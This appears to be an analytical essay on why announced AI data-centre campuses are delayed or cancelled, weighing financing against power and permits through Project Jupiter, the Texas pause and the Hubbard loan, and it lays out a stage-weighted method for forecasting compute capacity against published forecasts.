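Developers usually need a firm power contract to get a construction loan, but utilities want money before they build. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told regulators to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure that serves them (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh allows about $2 billion per GW for substations and grid work. If a utility asked for only 10% of that in advance, the developer of a 1 GW campus would need $200 million before it had the power contract that lenders want.

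A developer who can't raise that money gets no power, and an outsider would probably conclude that the grid was the problem.

A rich tenant can break this circle by promising to pay the lenders even if the power is late.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is the 2.2 GW Stargate campus that Oracle is renting in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developer, STACK, belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl. Salas (2026) reports in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* that the project has an $18 billion loan. However, it still had no assured power supply in September 2026.

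The original plan was to generate electricity on site with two gas-fired plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues used state and federal filings to trace the plan's problems. Each plant's application proposed a limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. In December 2025 state officials found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing more than 7,000 comments. The sponsors also hadn't secured all the equipment. The application for one plant listed 34 turbines of two different makes, "depending on availability for purchase".

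In April Oracle withdrew both applications and asked to use fuel cells instead, which would emit only about 37 tons a year. But fuel cells also need gas. The pipeline's builder, Transwestern, had agreed to have it working by 15 August 2026, but in March the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April staff at the federal energy regulator, FERC, objected because the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. Transwestern missed the deadline to resolve the objection, and in May FERC began a full review that requires a study of routes avoiding state land. Transwestern has since told FERC under oath that no workable alternative exists.

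Money solved one of these problems, because Oracle could pay for cleaner equipment. It couldn't buy permission to cross state land.

The published dates for the campus differ by more than two years:

| Date of statement | Source | Expected milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Project's public schedule | Operations in late 2026 |
| June 2026 | Oracle | Delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027 |
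| June 2026 | SemiAnalysis | First power in 2029 |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg, relayed by Reuters | Opening in 2028, "as planned" |

Oracle's June date could refer to the first building and the 2028 date to the whole campus, so the two may be compatible. Neither fits SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is at least 18 months later than Oracle's June guidance. SemiAnalysis has the better evidence because it bases its date on specific regulatory obstacles. Its estimate could still be too pessimistic if the site gets a temporary power source.

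### Does Oracle still owe rent?

In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a "force majeure" notice, a claim that events beyond its control excuse a contractual duty. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power, but said the day the news broke that the project "remains on our planned schedule". Oracle's shares fell about 4%.

The best account of the contract comes from one unnamed person quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters story. According to this person, Oracle is responsible for securing the power, can't end the lease under any circumstances, and must pay the cost of the debt. The notice lets Oracle pay a lower, development-stage rent for longer. The full rent would then start late but last as long as originally planned. If this is right, Oracle still owes rent and is trying to postpone the increase.

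Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. It earns 9% a year on that during development ($270 million) and expects about 11% after completion ($330 million), so a year's delay would reduce its income that year by about $60 million. Oracle has much more to lose, because it would have to cover the interest on a fully drawn $18 billion loan while the campus produced no computing. At an assumed rate of 7%, that interest would be $1.26 billion a year.

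Lenders can accept an uncertain power supply on these terms because they are relying mainly on Oracle's ability to pay. The loan is therefore good evidence that Project Jupiter has money, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the project will have electricity.

The lenders still have reasons to worry. Even before the notice, banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on sites leased to Oracle, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Wallstreetcn. A power problem at one campus could make investors less willing to buy loans for other campuses.

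### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered an audit of data centres applying to connect to the Texas grid. His office announced in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) that regulators had to finish it before "any data center project moves forward". But Abbott's letter to the regulators (2026) stopped only "additional" data centres from getting approval, so projects that already had it could continue. About 300 large projects faced possible delays and many others fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

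In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. This closed off a common way around the first order, because a developer who builds a gas plant to avoid the grid still needs an air permit. In October two campaign groups found that some construction permits were still going through, and the agency shut down its automated filing system.

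Abbott lost his re-election race to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reported that she had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passed new protections. Ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT, the grid operator, had finished collecting information about the projects' effects on communities. The agency then resumed its reviews, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026).

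The pause on new grid approvals continued into December. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects. It planned to publish its findings on 10 December, and regulators were due to discuss them a week later, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). If Hinojosa keeps her promise after taking office in January, the pause could last until the legislature's regular session ends in May 2027, nearly ten months after it began.

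In August, Morgan Stanley expected the audit to disrupt timing in the near term but not to cause a fundamental collapse, according to Fortune (2026). That was reasonable for projects with tenants and committed capital, but a pause can also affect whether a weaker project gets money. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to treat the audit as a condition for financing as well as for a grid connection. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns developers whose contracts have deadlines tied to grid connection dates to check whether they can get extensions.

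Credit also became more expensive while developers waited, so a project that the grid operator delayed in August could fail in December because its developer could no longer afford a loan.

### Local opposition

Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that moratoriums on data centres mostly affected places where few companies wanted to build. By April at least 12 states had considered moratorium bills, and four counties in Indiana had enacted moratoriums, although none of those counties had a data centre. Maine nearly enacted the first statewide ban, which its governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there.

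Events since then have weakened that argument. Texas halted new data centre permits pending an ERCOT audit, and the state has about a quarter of the country's planned AI buildout, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* notes that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, also voted in September to pause new applications. Virginia has more operating data centres than any other state.

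Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that opposition often kills proposals that exist only on paper but rarely stops a well-funded project, though it can delay one by months. This claim has held up better than their other one. Whether a developer can overcome opposition also depends partly on money. Morgan Stanley separates objections that a developer can address through design, such as those about water use and emissions, from "societal objections" that it can't. A rich developer can afford a cooling system that uses less water and a poor one can't, so the same protest may only raise the cost of one project while ending another.

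### Hubbard's $15 billion loan

Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas, with its own gas-fired power plant. Banks led by Morgan Stanley arranged about $15 billion of debt. In August the investment firm Eagle Point led a riskier $1.3 billion loan, which completed the financing for the first phase and allowed Nexus to make its final investment decision, according to *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026).

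Google has guaranteed the safer debt, but its guarantee starts only when the data centre is finished. Until then, investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns, so the *Financial Times* expected the bonds to have junk ratings. Generating its own power lets Nexus avoid the grid queue but makes the project harder to finance, because lenders have to assess a power station as well as a data centre. Investors in Meta's Project Walleye, which has a similar design, received a higher yield for that extra risk. The $15 billion doesn't include Anthropic's chips, which need a separate loan.

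Octus reported that the banks expected bonds or other loans to repay this debt in the autumn. But the high-yield market was shut for much of that time, so the banks probably still held most of the debt in early December.

The unsold debt is unlikely to stop construction at Hubbard, because the banks have already committed the money. It is more likely to hurt the next borrower, because a bank that can't sell its old loans has less room for new ones. A developer in another state could be refused credit partly because banks still hold the Texas debt.

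### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a developer is halfway through building a 1 GW campus that will cost $12 billion, excluding chips. Lenders provide 80% of the money, and the developer has to spend its own $2.4 billion first. The loan's interest rate is 8%, between the roughly 7% and 10% that investors earned on two Applied Digital bonds described in Project Finance International's *DC deals go short*. As in the earlier building example, the finished campus earns 12% of its cost each year after running costs. The table shows the cost of a one-year wait for power at two stages of construction.

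| | Half built | Just finished |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Developer's share | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Loan drawn | $3.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Extra interest | $0.29 billion | $0.77 billion |
| Rent missed that year | $1.44 billion | $1.44 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.73 billion** | **$2.21 billion** |

The developer of the half-built campus must pay the $290 million of interest in cash, which is equal to 12% of its original stake. It loses a year's rent if the lease ends on a fixed date, but if the lease starts on delivery, it receives all the rent a year late. At a 10% discount rate, that delay would make a 15-year lease worth about $1 billion less today.

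Waiting is far more expensive once the chips have been bought. If $30 billion of chips with a five-year life sit unused for a year, their owner loses about $6 billion of value, more than three times the developer's loss on the half-built campus. This is a good reason to delay ordering chips until the power is certain, and it makes staged chip loans like Anthropic's attractive.

A late power connection can therefore cause a funding shortfall even in a project that was fully financed. If the developer can't find the extra $290 million, it will default on its loan.

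### Why the published causes are unreliable

Oracle and OpenAI dropped their expansion at Abilene after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* also cites reliability problems at the site. A database that allows only one cause per project would have to list financing, demand or engineering and omit the other two reported causes.

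Sponsors also have reasons not to mention money problems. A developer that admits lenders turned it down will find it harder to persuade the next one, and a listed company could see its shares fall. Blaming a slow utility or a hostile council does less damage. Force majeure clauses also commonly cover government action but not a lack of funds, so a company that wants to postpone a payment has a legal reason to emphasise permits and power.

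In a hypothetical group of 100 cancelled projects, 30 lacked only power, 20 lacked only money and 50 lacked both. If every sponsor with both problems blamed power, 80 cancellations would be recorded as power failures and 20 as money failures, even though 70 of the projects lacked money. Supplying power alone to all 100 would have saved 30, and supplying money alone would have saved 20.

The order of events adds another bias. A project that fails to get power may never apply for a construction loan, so no one learns whether lenders would have refused it. If grid connections became easier to get, more weak projects would reach lenders, and recorded financing failures could rise even if lenders became no stricter.

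### Data that could separate them

The most useful record would show when each project secured land, power, permits, a tenant and financing, and how much money was committed and spent. It would also list every obstacle that remained when work stopped, and include loan applications that lenders rejected. Lenders have much of this information but seldom publish it.

ERCOT's audit could supply some of the evidence. Abbott's letter asked for details of each project's ownership, public subsidies and power supply, but not for proof of loans or equity. Pillsbury expects the checks to cover "project maturity", which might include financing. If ERCOT also published whether each project had committed capital before August, researchers could compare how many financed and unfinanced projects were completed after the pause. Because the same order delayed all of them, a much higher completion rate among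 the financed projects would suggest that money mattered, although those projects probably had better tenants too.

A change of owner or tenant can also help show whether money or power stopped a project. If a richer company takes over a stalled site and finishes it with the same power supply and permits, the site was workable and the problem was probably the previous sponsor's money or plans. Microsoft's takeover of the Norwegian project that OpenAI left is an early example, but it isn't yet known whether Microsoft will open the site.

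## How to turn announcements into a forecast of computing capacity

A forecaster can estimate how much capacity will open from the chance that each campus will be running by a given date. This chance accounts for every obstacle, so the forecaster doesn't need to know whether a lack of money or power will stop a particular campus.

Grid operators already make estimates like this because they must plan for data centres that may never be built. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the rules at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. For a large site due within three years, PJM requires a contract for electricity or a commitment to build. It discounts sites due in three to eight years according to the milestones they have passed. California's energy commission also adjusts for how quickly each site will grow and how much of its requested power it will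 use.

The same approach works for computing capacity. The forecaster sorts the announced gigawatts by stage, estimates the chance that capacity at each stage will be running by a fixed date, and allows for delay. Finally, the forecaster adjusts for events that could affect many campuses at once.

The forecaster first has to remove duplicates from the list, because one campus can appear in more than one utility's queue, as *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) warns. The forecaster also has to convert every entry to the same measure, either site power or IT power.

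### Sorting by stage

In this illustrative example, developers have announced 100 GW, and the forecaster wants to know how much of it will be running at the end of 2030.

| Stage | Announced | Chance of running by the end of 2030 | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financed and under construction | 20 GW | 90% | 18 GW |
| Site and tenant, but no money | 30 GW | 50% | 15 GW |
| Announced only | 50 GW | 10% | 5 GW |
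| **Total** | **100 GW** | | **38 GW** |

Half of the announced capacity contributes only 5 GW to the forecast. If developers announced another 50 GW with no backing, the announced total would rise by 50% and the forecast by 13%.

The forecast is much more sensitive to the middle row. Lowering that row's probability from 50% to 30% would reduce the total to 32 GW, and raising it to 70% would increase the total to 44 GW. The campuses in this row are also the hardest to judge, because they have passed the easy stages but still need a lender, so a forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on them.

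No one has yet measured these percentages for AI data centres. Energy projects offer a rough guide. Of the capacity for which developers requested a grid connection, 13% opened, and the share was 42% where they had signed a connection agreement. Better figures may come from trackers such as Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which compares more than 350 campuses announced since 2021 with their original plans.

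Weighting projects by probability still produces an overestimate if the probabilities are too high. The utility Georgia Power uses a "Load Realization Model" to forecast demand from large customers, and Georgia PSC staff, who advise the state's utility regulator, found that less demand had appeared than the model predicted. An earlier Georgia PSC filing suggests that the problem lay with projects at the earliest stage. The projects that dropped out were mostly data centres that hadn't signed a request or contract for electricity, and such projects made up about 54% of the pipeline in mid-2024. When they make up so much of the pipeline, a small error in the probability assigned to them can cause a large error in the forecast.

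In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, far above the grid's record (ERCOT 2026). Its chief executive said the forecast was probably too high, and ERCOT described it as "not a prediction of what will be built". ERCOT then offered its regulator two ways to correct the forecast. One applied the share of earlier computing projects that had connected by March 2026, and the other counted only projects that passed a new review. ERCOT reports that the regulator chose the review in June.

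A review uses current information about each project, while the historical rate came from projects that applied when the queue was much smaller. But a review can't show how often projects that look sound later fail. The stage-weighted method therefore needs a review to decide which row a campus belongs in and past outcomes to supply the percentage.

Careful adjustments can still produce different forecasts. For Texas in 2030, grid companies reported 208 GW of demand, which ERCOT reduced to 138 GW. The consulting firm Ascend expects 120 GW, assuming delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed projects, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

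### Adding delay

The 90% in the table is the chance of running by the end of 2030, so it already allows for delay. Many base rates instead measure whether a project ever opened, and using one of those requires a separate adjustment for delay. Suppose 90% were the chance that a financed campus ever opens, half of the 20 GW were due during 2030, and half of all campuses opened a year late. Of the 18 GW expected to open eventually, 9 GW would be due in 2030, and 4.5 GW of that would slip into 2031. The forecast would be 13.5 GW for the end of 2030 and 18 GW a year later.

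Build times limit what can open by a given date. Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years for reaching 1 GW of site power, and Epoch AI (2025) gives "2 years or less" for the faster sites. A campus that breaks ground in December 2026 and takes 2 to 3.6 years will reach 1 GW between December 2028 and the summer of 2030. If a sponsor promises a gigawatt by 2028 and hasn't started clearing land, the forecaster can put the chance of meeting that date close to zero without studying the sponsor's finances.

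These build times are approximate. Epoch AI measures them from when satellite images or permits first show land clearing. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is missing. Some of the dates for reaching 1 GW were still projections when Epoch AI published the figures.

In November 2025 Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of site power during 2026. The table compares the dates it projected with its later estimates of IT power, converted to site power by adding 20% for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 40% for the other two. These percentages follow the default allowances for cooling and other overheads in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

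| Site | Predicted to pass 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's New Carlisle campus | January 2026 | 1.1 GW by late March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1.3 GW by mid-June |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.8 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 GW in late November |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus | July 2026 | 1.2 GW around November |

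All five campuses seem to have missed their dates. New Carlisle was about two months late, Colossus 2 and Abilene were up to four months late, and the other two had probably not reached 1 GW more than six months after they were due. Part of the gap may be a change in measurement rather than slow building, because Epoch AI's estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. But these campuses were already under construction for some of the richest companies in the world, with less than a year to go, so a forecaster should add at least several months to the dates of weaker developers.

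A second set of projections had mixed results. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected that by October Meta Prometheus would have the computing power of 1 million Nvidia H100s, an AI chip forecasters often use as a unit. By late November Epoch AI put Prometheus at only 770,000. A Google-linked site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, due to reach 990,000 in mid-November, wasn't among the five largest. But Colossus 2 had reached 1.475 million, a third more than the 1.1 million expected by July, so a forecast that only adjusts downwards would miss some sites that exceed expectations.

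### Allowing for shared shocks

The total of 38 GW is an average, and the range around it depends on whether campuses fail independently or together. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) models each campus as either opening at full size or not opening at all, independently of the others. The paper makes that assumption to isolate the effect of individual projects. In a forecast of total capacity, treating campuses as independent would make the range far too narrow, because they share lenders and tenants.

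The simplest correction is to make two forecasts, one assuming developers can borrow easily and one assuming they can't. In the same example, suppose the chance that they can borrow easily is 75%.

| Stage | Announced | Chance with open credit | Expected | Chance with closed credit | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financed and under construction | 20 GW | 95% | 19 GW | 75% | 15 GW |
| Site and tenant, but no money | 30 GW | 60% | 18 GW | 20% | 6 GW |
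| Announced only | 50 GW | 12% | 6 GW | 4% | 2 GW |
| **Total** | **100 GW** | | **43 GW** | | **23 GW** |

The average is still 38 GW (75% of 43 plus 25% of 23), but the likely outcomes now cluster near 43 GW and 23 GW. If credit closes, expected capacity falls by two-thirds at campuses that still need a loan and by about a fifth at those that already have one.

The credit split greatly increases the risk of a bad outcome. If the 100 GW were 100 campuses of 1 GW each that failed independently, the chance of getting less than 30 GW would be about 1%. With the split, it is about 24%. Someone who used only the average of 38 GW would probably treat 25 GW as a freak event, when it is roughly the expected result in the closed-credit case.

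Large campuses widen the range further. If the 50 GW in the bottom row were five campuses of 10 GW, each with a 10% chance of opening, the chance that none opened would be 59%. The expected 5 GW could never be the actual result. The forecaster should list very large campuses one by one instead of applying an average to them.

A fall in revenue at Anthropic or OpenAI would affect many of the same campuses as a credit shock, and so would a statewide pause on grid connections. A forecaster could add a case for each, but would have to make up more percentages every time. Two or three cases are probably enough unless better data appears.

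### What a shortfall costs in months

When capacity is growing quickly, a large shortfall can amount to a fairly short delay. Suppose planned capacity doubles every T months, and a constant fraction s of it is always missing. The delay is then:

delay = T × log2(1/(1 − s))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the missing capacity. If half is missing, capacity has to double once to reach the planned level, which takes T months. If 30% is missing, the remaining 70% has to grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. That is about half a doubling, so it takes about T/2 months.

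| Doubling time | 30% missing | 50% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| 10 months | 5 months | 10 months | 23 months |
| 20 months | 10 months | 20 months | 46 months |

The shorter doubling times are Epoch AI's estimates for the largest single site. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power has doubled every 10 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months. Computing power grows faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. If both trends are right, computing per watt at the record-holding sites has risen by about 40% a year.

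Both trends rest on very few sites. The power trend has six data points and the computing trend has ten, and some records in each came from a site breaking its own record. A forecaster estimating total capacity should use the growth rate of the total, not of the largest site. For computing, the two rates match. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives the same seven-month doubling time as the largest site.

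The fraction s has to be the missing capacity divided by all planned capacity, which includes what is already running. In the illustrative example, 62 of the 100 announced gigawatts are missing. If 50 GW were already running, the plan would total 150 GW and the forecast would be 88 GW, so s would be 41% and the delay would be about eight months at a 10-month doubling time. Dividing by the announced 100 GW alone would give 62%, which would suggest a delay of 14 months.

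The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same pace during the delay, which Epoch AI's data give a reason to doubt. The three record-setting sites it expects in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts, which by the formula puts them about 10 months behind. On a line fitted through the last measured site and the planned ones, power doubles only every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, but if growth does slow that much, every shortfall means a delay twice as long.

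The missing share is also unlikely to stay constant, although assuming so is convenient. If investors lose money on early campuses and then stop lending, the missing share and the delay will both grow. In the extreme case, developers will stop building and capacity will never reach the planned level. But if most of the missing campuses are only late, the share will shrink as they open.

### How published forecasts used announcements

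Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined in 2024 whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would probably be possible by 2030. Its evidence included a press report that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a campus called Stargate for 2028, which might grow to 5 GW by 2030, and Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

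The Stargate in that report was never built as described, because OpenAI launched the project with other partners and spread it over several sites. But the conclusion has held up well. Two sites had passed 1 GW of IT power by November 2026, four years before the end of the forecast. A forecast that relies on an announcement that turns out to be wrong can still be right about the industry if another company builds something similar.

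Epoch AI's estimate of total capacity was much too low. Using growth rates from utilities and past construction, Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centres could have about 30 GW by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023, and called this "arguably conservative". Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about AI in Europe, puts the world total at about 30 GW by the start of 2026, with most of it in the United States. Epoch AI also estimated only what was feasible, and left open whether companies would pay for it.

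In 2025 another Epoch AI essay argued that growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. The essay estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the wait between planning and use. OpenAI's computing was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar stock of chips around 2030, but longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

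The slowdown didn't come when the essay predicted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in 2025, and that the company's president expected its computing bill to triple in 2026, to $50 billion. But the essay may have been wrong only about the timing. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implied growth of about 2.5-fold a year, slower than before, and in November 2026 the company was considering lowering that forecast. The sites planned for 2028 are also smaller than expected, which fits the essay's argument.

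The best-documented forecast is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean started with chip factories instead of data centres. He multiplied expected growth in chip production (1.65-fold a year) by expected growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold a year) and found that computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

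Dean's forecast has been slightly too low so far. He expected 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million by then. About 16 million of those were running, if chips take three months to install. To get from 20 million to 100 million by the end of 2027, the total would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year, well below the recent rate. AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), similarly found that growth in computing was mostly on schedule, although AI progress as a whole was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The possible exception was the largest training run, which seemed not to have grown.

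Dean's forecast for power was further off. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of what Europe 2031 estimates for almost the same date. The two may count different equipment, but Dean probably also assumed too little power per chip. A forecaster who starts with gigawatts therefore shouldn't assume that a chip forecast will be off by the same amount.

To divide the chips among companies, Dean used announced annual budgets rather than campus plans. For 2025, he cited plans of $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google, $100 billion at Amazon and $65 billion at Meta, or $320 billion in total. The four companies invested more than that. Together with Oracle, they invested about $448 billion that year, and Oracle's share was far less than the $128 billion difference. Large companies have recently invested at least as much as they budgeted for the next 12 months,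 whereas a developer's plan for a campus in 2030 is closer to an upper limit on what will be built.

Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, which is slower growth than the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast of 435 GW by 2030. It predicts that a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips will limit production. Under its forecast, capacity doubles roughly every year and a half. At that pace, a 30% shortfall would delay capacity by about nine months instead of five.

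For Europe, the same forecast adds up announced data centres, which total almost 21 GW by 2031, and assumes companies will build most of them. The forecasters acknowledge that some won't be built and that others aren't public yet, and hope the two errors partly cancel out. That is optimistic, given that OpenAI has already halted two projects there. If Europe's announcements had the same mix of project stages as the illustrative example, only about 8 GW would open. The forecast's world total would hardly change, because the forecasters think chip makers can sell everything they produce, so the chips would go elsewhere.

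Forecasts based on chip supply have therefore been more accurate so far than headlines about cancelled projects might suggest, and when they were wrong, they were mostly too low. But all these results come from a period when demand was rising and large companies could pay, so they don't show how accurate such forecasts would be if buyers ran out of money while factories could still produce chips.

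A forecaster can check the stage-weighted total against chip supply. If campuses totaling 60 GW look likely to open but chip makers can supply only enough for 45 GW, the other 15 GW will sit unused until more chips arrive. If there are enough chips for 80 GW, buildings and power are the limit, and campuses that get financed should fill quickly.

### Why site totals differ from one lab's computing

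Many forecasts are about a single company, such as how much computing capacity OpenAI will have in 2028. Adding up the sites that carry its name gives a poor estimate. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Abilene, then the only Stargate site running, supplied a small part of the 1.9 GW, and the rest came from other companies' data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

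Rental deals can quickly move computing capacity from one company to another. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, so it may have added as much as 30% to the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal didn't change world capacity, but a forecast that credited the site to xAI would have overestimated xAI's capacity and underestimated Anthropic's.

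The amount of computing a gigawatt supports also depends on the chips. In late November 2026, New Carlisle had 1,037 MW of IT power and computing equal to 818,000 H100s, while Abilene had 824 MW and the equivalent of 1,019,000. Abilene's newer Nvidia chips gave it about 25% more computing from 20% less power. OpenAI's computing also grew faster than its power in 2025, about fourfold compared with threefold. Delay can therefore have a small benefit, because a campus that opens a year late may open with better chips.

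No public list includes every site. Even Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers less than half of the world's AI computing, and smaller or foreign data centres are especially hard to find. Hyperscalers don't have to announce a site years ahead to attract lenders, so some of the capacity that will open in 2029 isn't on any list today. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, describes the apparent plateau after 2029 as "the edge of the dataset, not a forecast".

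Sites missing from a list of announced campuses can offset failures among the listed ones. Suppose the list yields a forecast of 38 GW, and hyperscalers also open 10 GW that no one had announced. The total would be 48 GW, even though the forecast for the listed campuses was exactly right. The further away the forecast date, the more a forecaster should add for unlisted sites, and the less useful a count of failed announcements is for predicting the total.

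A lab can also grow by taking a larger share of computing capacity, even if the industry builds less than planned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If a lab expected 15% of the planned total and the total came in 30% too low, the lab would still get the capacity it expected if its share rose to a little over 21%. That is plausible for the labs with the fastest-growing revenue, since they can outbid other customers. A shortage would then fall hardest on smaller companies and researchers, and might barely affect the largest training runs.

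### What should change the forecast

New information should change a forecast by as much as it changes the expected gigawatts, which often has little to do with how much attention it gets. The list below ranks signals from those that deserve the most weight to those that deserve the least. It uses the illustrative percentages and, for signals about a single project, assumes a 5 GW campus.

1. **Changes that affect most campuses.** If the chance of closed credit rises from 25% to 50%, the forecast falls from 38 GW to 33 GW. Bond yields for developers and revenue at the largest AI companies are the best early signs. Chip production matters as much if it is the tighter limit.
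2. **Trouble at a financed campus.** If work stops, or the opening slips past the forecast date, the forecast loses 4.5 GW. Satellite images can show this months before the sponsor admits it.
3. **Financial close.** When a campus with a site and tenant gets its money and starts construction, its chance rises from 50% to 90%, which adds 2 GW. The gain should be smaller if no one has paid for the chips.
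4. **A binding lease and a secure site.** These also add 2 GW to the forecast if the campus previously had only a press release. They come lower on the list because the tenant may be able to leave and the developer still has to find a lender. A firm power contract makes the promised date more believable.
5. **A change of tenant or owner.** This may greatly alter one lab's computing, but it changes the total only if the new company builds more, less or at a different speed.
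6. **A cancelled proposal with no money or tenant.** The forecast falls by 0.5 GW, or by nothing if the developer moves the same project to another county.
7. **A new announcement.** It adds at most 0.5 GW, and less if the forecast date is nearer than the time it takes to build.
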